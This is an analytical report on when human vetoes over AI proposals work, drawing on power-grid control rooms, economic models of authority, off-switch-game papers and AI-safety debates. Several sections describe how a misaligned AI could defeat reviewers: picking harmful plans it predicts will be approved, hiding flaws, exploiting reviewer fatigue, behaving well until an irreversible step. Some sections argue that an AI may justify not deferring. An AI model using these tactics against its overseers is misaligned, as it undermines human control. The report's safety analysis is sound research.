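# Comprehension gaps and the limits of human vetoes over misaligned AI

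## What a human veto is, and the ways people can fail to understand an AI's proposal

A human veto over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person's power to reject the system's proposals before they take effect. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that American policy, the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles all rely on human oversight or control, often without explaining what either involves. A veto works as a safeguard only if the person can tell a harmful proposal from a good one. Researchers disagree about how long people will be able to do that as AI systems surpass them in knowledge and reasoning.

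Electricity grids are an everyday example. TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and in large parts of Germany, and its operators check on the evening before each business day whether the next day's flows will overload any line. A tool named GridOptions suggests ways to prevent overloads by changing which lines connect to which inside the substations, which reroutes the power. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, describe it as one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a grid operator's control room. The first version covers nine substations. It calculates the flows for every arrangement within its scope at every time step of the day, including what happens if any single element fails, and narrows the results to about 20 or 30 day-long switching plans, from which the operator can pick one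 or none.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report in *GridOptions Tool* that fairly simple plans can often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. But operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it on a real grid, and a new set every day risked overwhelming them. Partly for that reason, and partly because the computation was slow, TenneT's first deployment offers a fixed shortlist, which the engineers revise perhaps once a month after going through new plans with the operators. Had TenneT kept the daily plans, an operator faced with thirty unfamiliar ones would have had the same right to refuse them, but might not have understood them well enough to judge which to refuse.

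Decision authority is the recognised right to approve or refuse what an AI system proposes. A veto is a refusal that stops a proposal from taking effect. The comprehension gap is the difference between what a reviewer can understand about a proposal and what they would need to understand to judge it. According to Manheim and Homewood, overseeing a whole system requires understanding its inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. The gap also depends on the reviewer. A senior operator may find a switching plan routine even if it baffles a ministry official.

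In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a related "capability-control gap" as what AI systems can do minus the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand and interrupt them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. The comprehension gap is narrower and easier to test, because an experimenter can give reviewers proposals of known quality and count their mistakes.

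A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as quoted by ASIS International, defines misalignment slightly more broadly, to include goals that conflict with the intentions of society at large.

### The claim and its two halves

This report examines the claim that a human veto protects people from misaligned AI only while the person holding it understands what the system proposes and why. On this view, when the gap in understanding is too large, the reviewer is guessing and refuses harmful and good proposals at the same rate. The veto is useful in the range of gaps, if there is one, where the AI is capable enough to do serious harm and people can still tell its harmful proposals from its good ones.

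Understanding what an AI proposes means knowing what will happen if the proposal goes ahead. Understanding why is a separate demand, which requires knowing the aim behind it. LF Energy, an open-source energy organisation that hosts a grid AI project, similarly writes that operators need to know what a system recommends, why, and how certain the recommendation is. But an engineer who asks "why" may want to know which overloaded line led to the recommendation, while someone worried about misalignment wants to know what the system is ultimately trying to bring about. An accurate answer about the line may not help with the second question.

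GridOptions has a known aim because its programmers wrote it down. The tool minimises line loads, both with the grid intact and with one element out, and it prefers plans with little switching. Any gap in people's understanding is therefore about predicting what a plan will do. By contrast, developers train a modern AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, and do not write its aims in by hand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts such agents with the subordinate in economists' usual picture of delegation, who has rival interests of his own. It argues that an AI agent may instead have inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from the agenda its user set.

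A reviewer cannot foresee every consequence of a proposal, so the system's aim serves as evidence about the consequences the reviewer cannot see. With perfect foresight, the aim would hardly matter, since a plan with only good consequences is good whoever wrote it. Suppose a power-grid switching plan clears tomorrow's overloads but also leaves one town dependent on a single line. An operator who trusts the system's purpose will treat that dependence as a side effect, while one who learned that the system's aim was to make the town easy to cut off would refuse the plan. Knowing the aim can also show how proposals that look harmless one at a time are connected. Knowing that the aim is good is not enough, though, because a well-meant plan can still go wrong.

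### Five sources of the gap

The most ordinary reason people fail to understand an AI's proposal is that they lack the relevant knowledge. A ministry official who has never heard of a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two sections of a substation, cannot judge a plan to open three of them. The official can learn about them or ask an engineer, as long as there are still engineers to ask. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns that once AI has replaced human expertise in a public body, the loss of skills makes it harder to renegotiate or revoke the delegation.

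Reasoning can also be too long to follow even when every step is easy. GridOptions allows at most three open couplers at a time. If each of its nine substations had ten possible split configurations (an invented figure), there would be 87,691 arrangements to compare at every time step and for every possible failure. An operator could check any one of them, but nobody could retrace the whole search in an evening. The operator can at least use their usual simulator to inspect the flows that the winning plan would produce. A long argument would be harder to evaluate if nobody could test its conclusion separately.

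People can also fail to understand a proposal because they lack the concepts it depends on. A capable telegraph engineer of 1850 could not have understood TenneT's plans, which depend on the behaviour of alternating current. Nobody had a theory of alternating current at the time, so no expert or book could have explained it. An AI system trained on grid data might similarly come to rely on a regularity that engineers have no concept of. GridOptions does not pose this problem, because its plans consist of ordinary switching.

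People can fail to understand an AI's proposals even when each one is simple, because there are too many of them or too little time. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the management term "span of control" for the number of agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Control room operators are also often short of time. Koster and colleagues observed operators at the electricity grid company TenneT and found that as the moment being forecast approaches, forecasts become more certain but operators have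 less time to think.

The last source is a surrounding system too complex for anyone to predict. On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), written by a 49-member panel and published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause. Earlier that day the French and Spanish operators had used an agreed procedure to damp oscillations in the grid. The procedure worked but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the normal range. Operators had to manually switch the devices that lower voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was connected. The first of three large losses of generation came at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Anyone whose job was to approve the damping procedure would have understood it and its purpose, and would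 very likely have approved it. This kind of gap can arise without AI. A more capable AI might predict such a cascade better than people can, or it might do no better.

### The right to decide and effective control

A person can keep the right to refuse but lose any real say in the decision. The standard account comes from economics: *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which goes to whoever has the information.

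In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss's favourite project would earn her a profit *B*. She learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that rises ever faster as she approaches certainty. The subordinate learns with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she takes her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, from which she can expect α*B*. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

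*E·B* + (1 − *E*)*·e·*α*·B* − *g*(*E*)

The middle term covers the cases in which she signs a proposal she does not understand. Signing is sensible because α is above zero, so she gains something on average, while choosing a project blindly could be disastrous. She keeps all her formal authority in these cases, but the subordinate has the real authority.

The boss's best level of effort to stay informed, *E*, satisfies (1 − *e*α)*B* = *g*′(*E*), where the left side is the benefit of a slightly higher chance of being informed. That benefit is 0.75*B* when *e* and α are both 0.5, but only 0.19*B* when both are 0.9. So the better informed and more trustworthy the subordinate is, the less reason she has to check him. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also make a boss more likely to rubber-stamp proposals.

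For misaligned AI, the model's weak point is α, which it treats as a fixed number that the boss can take into account. An official reviewing an AI's proposals has only a belief about α, and if she believes it is 0.9 when it is actually below zero, she will check as little as before and sign things that hurt her. One of the paper's footnotes considers a project that would cost the boss money. Even an uninformed boss can use her authority in that case, by refusing to sign until the subordinate shows her that his proposal is not the bad one. This requires what the paper calls hard information, which she can verify without effort once she sees it. There is no point in her holding out for an assurance that she cannot verify.

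Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI that advises managers, where a system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off. An operator can reject every plan on the list but cannot choose one that the software has already discarded. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A veto lets the reviewer intervene, but if the reviewer's picture of the situation and the list of choices both come from the system under review, that system does most of the sensing and deciding.

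None of this requires a change in the law. An agency can introduce an AI adviser with a rule that an official must approve each recommendation, then lose its engineers to retirement, and find ten years later that the rule still stands but the official has nobody to ask. Manheim and Homewood describe human sign-off on an effectively automated process as a veneer. It is hard to spot from outside. Counting refusals doesn't settle the matter, because Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates hold back projects they expect to be rejected. A long run of approvals may therefore mean that the boss is powerless or that everyone respects her judgement. Delegation alone also doesn't prove that people have lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

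### Where the gap already exists

In late 2026 the gap is widest inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that AI agents led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Companies have reported that their teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. People still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. They read less than 0.01% of agent activity, which is evidence of a gap in volume but doesn't show how well they understand what they do read. OpenAI has warned that if AI systems come to build their own successors and developers are careless about it, people could become unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

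Grids are mostly at an earlier stage. NESO, the British system operator, found tools for optimising grid topology partially developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators, and judged the technology immature. TenneT limits the gap by keeping the list short and familiar. Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, has gone further in one routine task. Its AI tool decides how much reserve power the grid needs and activates it automatically. Staff keep an overview but do not approve or reject individual decisions in advance.

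There are four views on what a human veto can do as AI proposals become harder for reviewers to understand. The first is that there is no period when a veto is useful, because an AI capable of serious harm will already be beyond its reviewers' ability to judge. The second is that checking work is often much easier than producing it, so people can go on vetting proposals they could never have written. Supporters of scalable oversight (methods by which a weaker overseer, usually with AI help, supervises a stronger AI) hold the third view, and expect this help to extend the period when a veto is useful. The fourth is that human checks fail earlier, while reviewers could still have understood what they were approving.

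## When approval is no better than a guess

The four views differ on how well people will be able to tell an AI's harmful proposals from its good ones as the comprehension gap grows. A small model shows how well people need to be able to do this.

An AI system makes a long series of proposals, and a share *p* of them is harmful. A good proposal that goes ahead brings a benefit *B*, and a harmful one costs *L*. A refused proposal changes nothing and counts as zero. The reviewer refuses a share *h* of the harmful proposals, her catch rate, and a share *f* of the good ones, her false-refusal rate. If everything goes ahead without review, the average proposal is worth

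(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

and with the reviewer in place it is worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

Subtracting the first from the second gives what the veto adds over approving everything:

*phL* − (1 − *p*)*fB*

The first term is the harm she prevents, and the second is the benefit she loses by refusing good proposals. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) traces the same accept-or-reject problem, with a different loss for each kind of mistake, to the economists Sah and Stiglitz.

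A veto also has to do better than refusing everything, which amounts to not using the AI and is worth zero. Both comparisons turn on one ratio,

*R* = (1 − *p*)*B* / (*pL*)

which is the total benefit of the good proposals divided by the total harm of the bad ones. The veto beats approving everything when *R* is below *h*/*f*, and it beats refusing everything when *R* is above (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*). So it is worth having only when

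(1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*) < *R* < *h*/*f*

The left-hand condition means the proposals she approves do good on average, and the right-hand condition means the ones she refuses would have done harm on average.

When the reviewer is guessing, *h* equals *f*, so both ratios equal 1 and no value of *R* lies between them. A reviewer who refuses a random quarter of all proposals keeps three quarters of the gain or loss the AI would have produced without her. She would have done better to approve everything if it was a gain, or refuse everything if it was a loss.

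### A worked example

Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful, *B* = 1 and *L* = 50, so that *R* is 1.98. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses the same 50-to-1 ratio between a missed catastrophe and a false alarm to model people who approve a coding agent's actions, and notes that the ratio is chosen rather than measured. Approving everything yields 0.49 per proposal. A careful reviewer with *h* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.05 raises that to about 0.84. A struggling reviewer with *h* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.25 lowers it to about 0.39, even though she still spots harm better than chance. The table varies *L* and holds everything else fixed. Refusing everything yields zero in every row.

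| *L* | *R* | Approve everything | Careful reviewer | Struggling reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.8 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.20 | −4.01 | −0.06 | −2.76 |

Reviewing also takes time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds a penalty for each review to a decision rule of this kind. With *L* at 50, the careful reviewer adds 0.35 per proposal, so her veto is no longer worthwhile if the penalty for a review is more than about a third of the value of a good proposal.

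### The two edges of the window

The window is the range of comprehension gaps in which a veto is useful. Its lower edge is the point where the possible harm becomes large enough to justify review. In the example, the careful reviewer's veto becomes useful once *L* exceeds about 6. Below that, her occasional refusals of good proposals lose more value than she saves by stopping harm, even if she understands everything.

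The upper edge is the point beyond which the reviewer can't tell harmful proposals from good ones well enough to keep *R* inside the band. Because *R* contains *L*, this edge depends on the stakes as well as on the reviewer's understanding. The struggling reviewer's veto is worth having only when the loss from a harmful proposal is between about 83 and 106. For the careful reviewer, the range is about 6 to 470. Above 470, the harm from the one in five harmful proposals she misses outweighs the benefit of all the good ones she lets through, and it would be better to switch the system off. If the loss were 10,000, a reviewer with the same false-refusal rate would need to catch more than 99% of harmful proposals.

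A more capable AI is likely to be harder to understand, which narrows the band, and able to do more damage, which moves *R* towards its lower limit. So the window can close while reviewers still do considerably better than chance, and it closes at the latest when they are only guessing.

In practice, nobody knows *p* for an AI system that might be misaligned. If *p* is a thousandth of what people suppose, reviewing wastes good proposals. If *p* is 20% and *L* is 50, even the careful reviewer's approvals lose more than they gain. She cannot tell from her own refusals which case she is in unless somebody later establishes which refusals were right.

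### Deferring to a human who errs

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known formal work on this question, approaches it from the machine's point of view. It models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which is unsure what they are. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Waiting makes sense only if it is better than both other options, which is the same double test that a veto has to pass.

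They prove that waiting is never worse when the human is perfectly rational, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the human presses the switch at random, waiting never beats the better alternative. For the cases in between, they suppose that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting is then

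*σ*² · E[*π*′] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*)

where *π*′ is how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her approval has nothing to do with the value, the first term is zero and only a loss remains. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child a big red off switch.

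In the paper's model, the human reviewer approves an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means noisier judgement. With the worked example's numbers and *β* = 16, she catches 96% of harmful proposals but refuses 48% of the good ones, because a benefit of 1 is hard to detect with that much noise. The average proposal is then worth slightly less than it would be with no review. Under this rule, false refusals cancel the value of a veto well before the reviewer starts to miss many disasters. But the rule assumes that larger harms are easier to see, which is plausible for a robot about to drive into a wall and much less so for a plan whose danger lies in a mechanism the reviewer has never heard of.

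Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the bell curve and the particular pattern of mistakes. They find that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers, which correspond to *p*, *B*, *L*, *h* and *f*. Their value of waiting is the value of a reviewed proposal given above. (The proof has the correct formula. The theorem as printed has a wrong subscript.)

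The test becomes very demanding when the AI is usually right. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure its owner, Alice, would like a certain hotel. Booking it is worth 45 on average if she would and −5 if she would not, so *R* is 81. Alice's catch rate must therefore exceed 81 times her false-refusal rate. If she is equally likely to err in either direction, she can be wrong at most about 1.2% of the time, the threshold Neth reports. Above that, the assistant serves her better by booking without asking.

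Neth points out that consulting Alice does harm here only because her answer is binding. If the assistant could hear her answer and then decide for itself, asking her could not make things worse on average. An organisation could similarly treat its reviewer's refusals as advice and overrule those it thinks are mistaken, but then someone else would have to understand the proposal well enough to judge it.

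Other papers reach similar conclusions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a robot which infers its owner's preferences from her orders should obey every order only if she never errs, and that the worse her orders are, the more it can eventually gain for her by disobeying some. They still recommend leaning towards obedience for now, because the robot's model of her may be wrong. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a programmer's error in that model can remove the robot's reason to accept a shutdown. And according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), an AI dealing with a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants. An AI that is confidently wrong about people's interests lacks that uncertainty, and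 it can justify ignoring people with the same reasoning as the hotel assistant.

### Deferring to a human who sees less

A human can reason perfectly and still lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

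If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which yields 1 on average. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the human still avoids the crash but no longer blocks old code that would have worked. So even with a flawless human and an AI that shares her aims, asking every time is not the best policy.

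Garber and colleagues also show that an AI with no relevant information beyond the human's can always defer to her without making the outcome worse, while an AI that has all of the human's relevant information never needs to defer. The second case is close to a very wide comprehension gap, except that the human may still know better than anyone what she wants. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving more information to a human who ignores the AI's reasons for consulting her can make the joint result worse, so small improvements in understanding do not always help.

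Ignorance can also stop a person from using a veto she has. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way, but the floor operator cannot see that. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so she expects a gain of 49 and lets it go ahead. Because the bracket is failing, the expected result is actually −840. Tong calls the set of such cases a slab of avoidable harm. This harm disappears if the operator can treat the robot's asking as a reliable sign of danger, because she then halts the grab without needing to know about the bracket.

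A human who understands very little can still exercise a useful veto if the AI tells her when to use it. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained a human player and an AI player together in a simple grid world with lava. The human player did not know the goal and, when consulted, picked at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The AI learned to consult the human near the lava, and the pair finished with no safety violations.

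These arrangements all depend on the AI and the human having the same or nearly the same goals. Garber and colleagues name the shared payoff as a key assumption of this line of work. A misaligned robot whose goal was to make the shelf collapse would have no reason to raise the alarm, and its silence would suggest to the operator that all was well.

### Harmful proposals chosen to look good

A reviewer's 80% catch rate applies when nobody has selected the harmful proposals for their appearance. A misaligned AI that can predict her verdicts will submit plans it expects her to approve. Suppose she would refuse 80 of the 100 harmful plans available to it, and it predicts her verdict correctly 90% of the time. It wrongly expects her to approve 8 of those 80, and correctly expects her to approve 18 of the other 20. If it submits only plans from those 26, her catch rate falls to 31%. If its predictions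 are right 99% of the time, her catch rate is about 4%, which is lower than the 5% rate at which she refuses good proposals.

When *h* is below *f*, the lower limit of the band is above 1 and the upper limit is below 1, so no level of stakes makes the veto worth having. A refusal is then weak evidence that the proposal was good. Ignorance alone reduces a reviewer to guessing, and only selection can make her do worse than that.

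Human approval can select for hidden flaws even when the AI is not scheming. Developers train models partly on human approval, and Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the people giving approval have only partial information, this training can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. An AI that intended harm would hide flaws deliberately. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports test games run with language models, and in at least one of them, greater capability helped the side hiding a flaw more than the side looking for it.

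Selection is limited because the AI needs a supply of harmful plans that look harmless. An operator at TenneT can run a switching plan through her own simulator, which will show whether it overloads a line tomorrow, however persuasive the case for the plan. The AI would have to move the harm somewhere the simulator doesn't cover, and there are more such places when the comprehension gap is wider.

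A shortage of good disguises also changes what the AI proposes. Suppose that, like Aghion and Tirole's subordinates, the AI in the worked example drops the 80% of its harmful plans that the reviewer would refuse and submits good proposals in their place. The share of harmful proposals falls from 1% to 0.2%. She then catches none of them, yet the average proposal is worth about 0.85, slightly more than when she was catching 80%. If the AI instead replaces every plan it drops with a better-disguised one, the share stays at 1% and her veto is worse than useless. Her catch rate is zero in both cases, so we can learn little about a veto's worth from a low measured catch rate unless we also know what the AI would have proposed without the veto.

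### Repeated attempts

An AI whose plan needs many separate approvals runs a considerable risk of being caught, even by a poor reviewer. If a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful proposal, the probability of catching at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

This helps only if a catch leads to action beyond refusing the one proposal, such as an investigation or a shutdown. That is hard because nothing marks which refusals were of harmful proposals. If 1% of proposals are harmful, and reviewers refuse 10% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, only about one refusal in fifty concerns a harmful proposal. Somebody would have to follow up all fifty and understand them well enough to recognise the harmful one. On average, nine harmful proposals would get through before the first catch.

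The attempts also have to be independent, and a gap in understanding tends to make them dependent. A 10% catch rate could mean that each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, or that the reviewer always recognises one kind of harm in ten and never the others. In the second case, an AI that keeps to a single kind of harm faces a 10% risk of discovery however many times it tries. Adding reviewers who trained on the same material may not help much, since they are likely to miss the same harms. Fatigue also makes attempts dependent. Turan's simulation assumes that a reviewer becomes less reliable after 25 reviews. When the simulated system sends most routine actions for review, an attacker who hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones gets it approved 40% of the time.

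When one miss can do irreversible damage, a reviewer has to stop every harmful proposal, and this becomes less likely as the number of proposals grows. Neth makes this point about AI systems that act without asking, where a single case could be catastrophic, and it applies equally to a single failed veto. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful proposals has about a 1% chance of stopping 20 in a row, and even one who catches 99% has an 18% chance of letting at least one through.

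## The view that no useful window exists

Some researchers think that a human veto will never be much use against a dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known argument for this view in June 2022. He holds that people will be able to check an AI's plans only if the AI is too weak to change humanity's prospects.

Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI searches through options that people never consider, so its overseers cannot work through the possibilities themselves. Its outputs take effect in a world that people only partly understand, so they cannot tell from reading a plan whether the results will be good. A plan that achieves something people cannot already do must also rely on some fact that the AI has worked out and they have not. If you can foresee every effect of an AI's plan before it runs, he argues, that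 AI is much weaker than humans are in the relevant field. He adds that you could not foresee as much about a human as clever as you who was trying to fool you.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who received a complete and accurate design for one might follow every line of the drawing and still not know that cold air would come out. The machine compresses a fluid, lets it give off heat outdoors, and then lets it expand and evaporate indoors, where it absorbs heat. Nobody at the time knew the physics that makes this work. The designer has hidden nothing, so more honesty would not help. The reader is in the same position as the telegraph engineer of 1850 looking at TenneT's switching plans. He expects an AI to be capable of such surprises in any field that people understand poorly, including the human mind, so a plan might work by affecting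 the person who reads it.

### Usefulness against comprehensibility

Yudkowsky thinks an AI is useful only if it is powerful enough to enable a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from building a misaligned AI. He expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, about five others will be able to as well, so a cautious developer who runs only weak, safe systems is just waiting for someone else to cause the disaster. His example of a pivotal act, which he calls a mild overestimate of what is required, is burning all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He thinks no plan is both powerful enough to do something like that and simple enough for people to check before they carry it out.

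Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued about this trade-off in late 2021. Yudkowsky complained that optimists switch between two pictures of a helpful AI. They imagine it giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is, but when asked how powerful it is, they imagine it supplying megabytes of instructions for nanotechnology that no human could check. He wanted an example of one plan that was both powerful and safe. Shah suggested AI assistants that label the parts of a neural network in human terms, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky answered that better transparency might give people stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them, but no way to stop it.

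Keep The Future Human, which also argues against building superintelligence, is more hopeful about weaker systems. It expects huge benefits from narrow tools, passive "oracles" that answer questions, and combinations of AI and ordinary software that people can monitor and understand.

The two positions are compatible because they measure usefulness against different goals. TenneT's operators can check GridOptions' plans and benefit from them, but the tool will never stop a rival company from training a dangerous model. A more capable grid AI could do serious harm by blacking out a region, and an operator might still catch the plan that would do it. That case fits the earlier definition of a window. If Yudkowsky is right about pivotal acts, nothing people can safely obtain during the window will protect them from the AI that somebody builds next, but this does not show that the window is empty.

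### The argument as premises

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. To avoid a catastrophe from AI, people need plans that they could not have devised themselves.
2. People cannot foresee all the effects of such plans.
3. If people cannot foresee all the effects of a plan, they cannot rule out catastrophic ones.
4. An AI able to produce such plans will by default be misaligned, and will propose plans whose harm its reviewers do not see.
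5. Therefore human approval of the plans that matter most is no better than a guess.

Premise 1 depends partly on politics, since people need a pivotal act only if they cannot stop dangerous projects by agreement. It also assumes that people lack insight, when they may only lack labour. Yudkowsky told Shah that if a modest task such as reviewing the literature were enough to save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on having humans do it. This argument is fair for literature reviews but less convincing for work that no human workforce could finish in time, such as labelling every component of a large neural network, where each label might be easy to check.

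Premise 2 is close to true by definition, but it is also true of most large human plans. The operators who damped the oscillations on the Iberian grid on the day of the 2025 blackout did not foresee everything that would follow. People routinely approve things without knowing all the effects, and their approvals are often much better than guesses.

### From unforeseen effects to harmful ones

Premise 3 is the weakest step. To rule out a catastrophe, a reviewer needs a limit on what a plan can do, and she can sometimes find one without knowing everything the plan will do.

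Suppose a thirteenth-century abbot receives a working air conditioner and a power supply. He could run it in a barn with a goat for a month and find that the barn gets cold and the goat survives. He would have learned no physics, but he would have good evidence that the machine does not quickly kill whatever is near it. The trial would not have revealed the worst harm air conditioners went on to do. For decades, many contained chlorofluorocarbons, which leaked and damaged the ozone layer. That damage took many machines and many years, and it happened in a part of the atmosphere the abbot had never heard of.

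Premise 3 fails most clearly for bounded tasks. GridOptions can propose only a limited set of switching arrangements, so engineers can find the worst overload any of them would cause without understanding why the tool ranks one plan above another. A more capable AI working within the same limits would have the same worst case, provided the limits hold and the engineers' model of the grid covers the kind of harm in question.

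Premise 3 also fails when people can undo a step before it does lasting damage. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers who can see only one step ahead may need to choose a step from which they could recover, and keep enough resources to find the next one. They also don't have to grasp every detail. A manager doesn't need to know how a safety test works if only its result matters to her decision. But if the decision depends on an assumption she only half understands, she has to resolve it, rely on someone whose understanding she has good reason to trust, or decline to decide.

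Premise 3 is much stronger for open-ended action. If people follow instructions for building a molecular machine that builds further machines, there is no obvious limit on the harm short of disaster, and even a small trial might cause one. Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to this lack of second chances, since nobody can learn from a first serious failure that kills everyone. The premise is also strong when a system chooses its outputs to mislead, because the absence of visible harm is then poor evidence that a plan is safe, as with the selected proposals discussed earlier. Even reversible steps offer less protection in that case, because a misaligned AI could behave well through all of them and wait for a step that people cannot undo.

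Shah thought there was some room between these extremes. If an AI only states its plans and people carry them out, a lethal plan has to be complicated enough that those people don't realise where it leads. He thought there was a real chance that measures like this would prevent extinction until AI was capable of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement. He replied that plans powerful enough to save the world in human hands are also powerful enough to destroy it, and that if they are too weak for either, the AI might as well be a rock. His reply leaves open how well a plan's harm can be hidden from the people carrying it out. Shah expected AI reasoning to deepen gradually, and took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. A gradual change would give people more practice with plans that are only slightly beyond them.

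As the earlier worked example showed, a veto can be worthwhile even if the reviewer misses some harmful proposals, but she can tolerate fewer misses as the possible loss grows. When that loss is human extinction, being unable to rule out harm is almost a sufficient reason to refuse a proposal.

However, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. To reject the AI systems he expects, he must think catastrophe is likely, not just possible. Premise 3 cannot establish that likelihood, so the argument depends heavily on premise 4's claim that the AI will be misaligned.

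### The delegator who does not know what to look for

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's argument applies even if the AI deceives no one. In 2024 he wrote that if he picked a random item he had bought for his house, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He hadn't noticed them when he bought the item because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to do better. For instance, someone with a badly placed screen may get a sore neck hours later and need some time to work out why.

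Wentworth expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI. He thinks they will accept research with important flaws that they never notice, because they do not fully understand what they want or which features of the work matter. Paul Christiano, whose views Wentworth was contrasting with his own, rejects this picture, and the two camps have argued at length over the example of portable air conditioners. Wentworth argues that if survival depends on a single property of an AI system that people cannot check, then checking all the others will not make delegation safe, so he does not need to show that most properties are hard to check.

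The logic is sound, but how much follows depends on what happens to properties that nobody checks. If the crucial property is present 95% of the time anyway, delegation will usually work, though nobody will be able to tell when it hasn't. Wentworth gives successful delegation of most alignment work a significant chance, though he doesn't expect it. His household examples are mostly flaws that people can live with. A chair that slowly hurts your neck can sell for years, while one that collapses at once soon gets a bad reputation. The examples are therefore good evidence that slow or obscure flaws escape notice, but weaker evidence about quickly fatal ones. With AI, though, people might not survive the first quickly fatal flaw to learn from it.

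Wentworth's argument is a problem for the advice that decision-makers need to understand only what matters, because they may not know what matters. Barrett and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to borrow from people who study a related problem. They wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI coding agent. When they compared it with a report on insider risk from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, they found they had not considered that the AI might influence employees for the worse. This method works only for dangers that someone has already thought about.

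### The book and its critics

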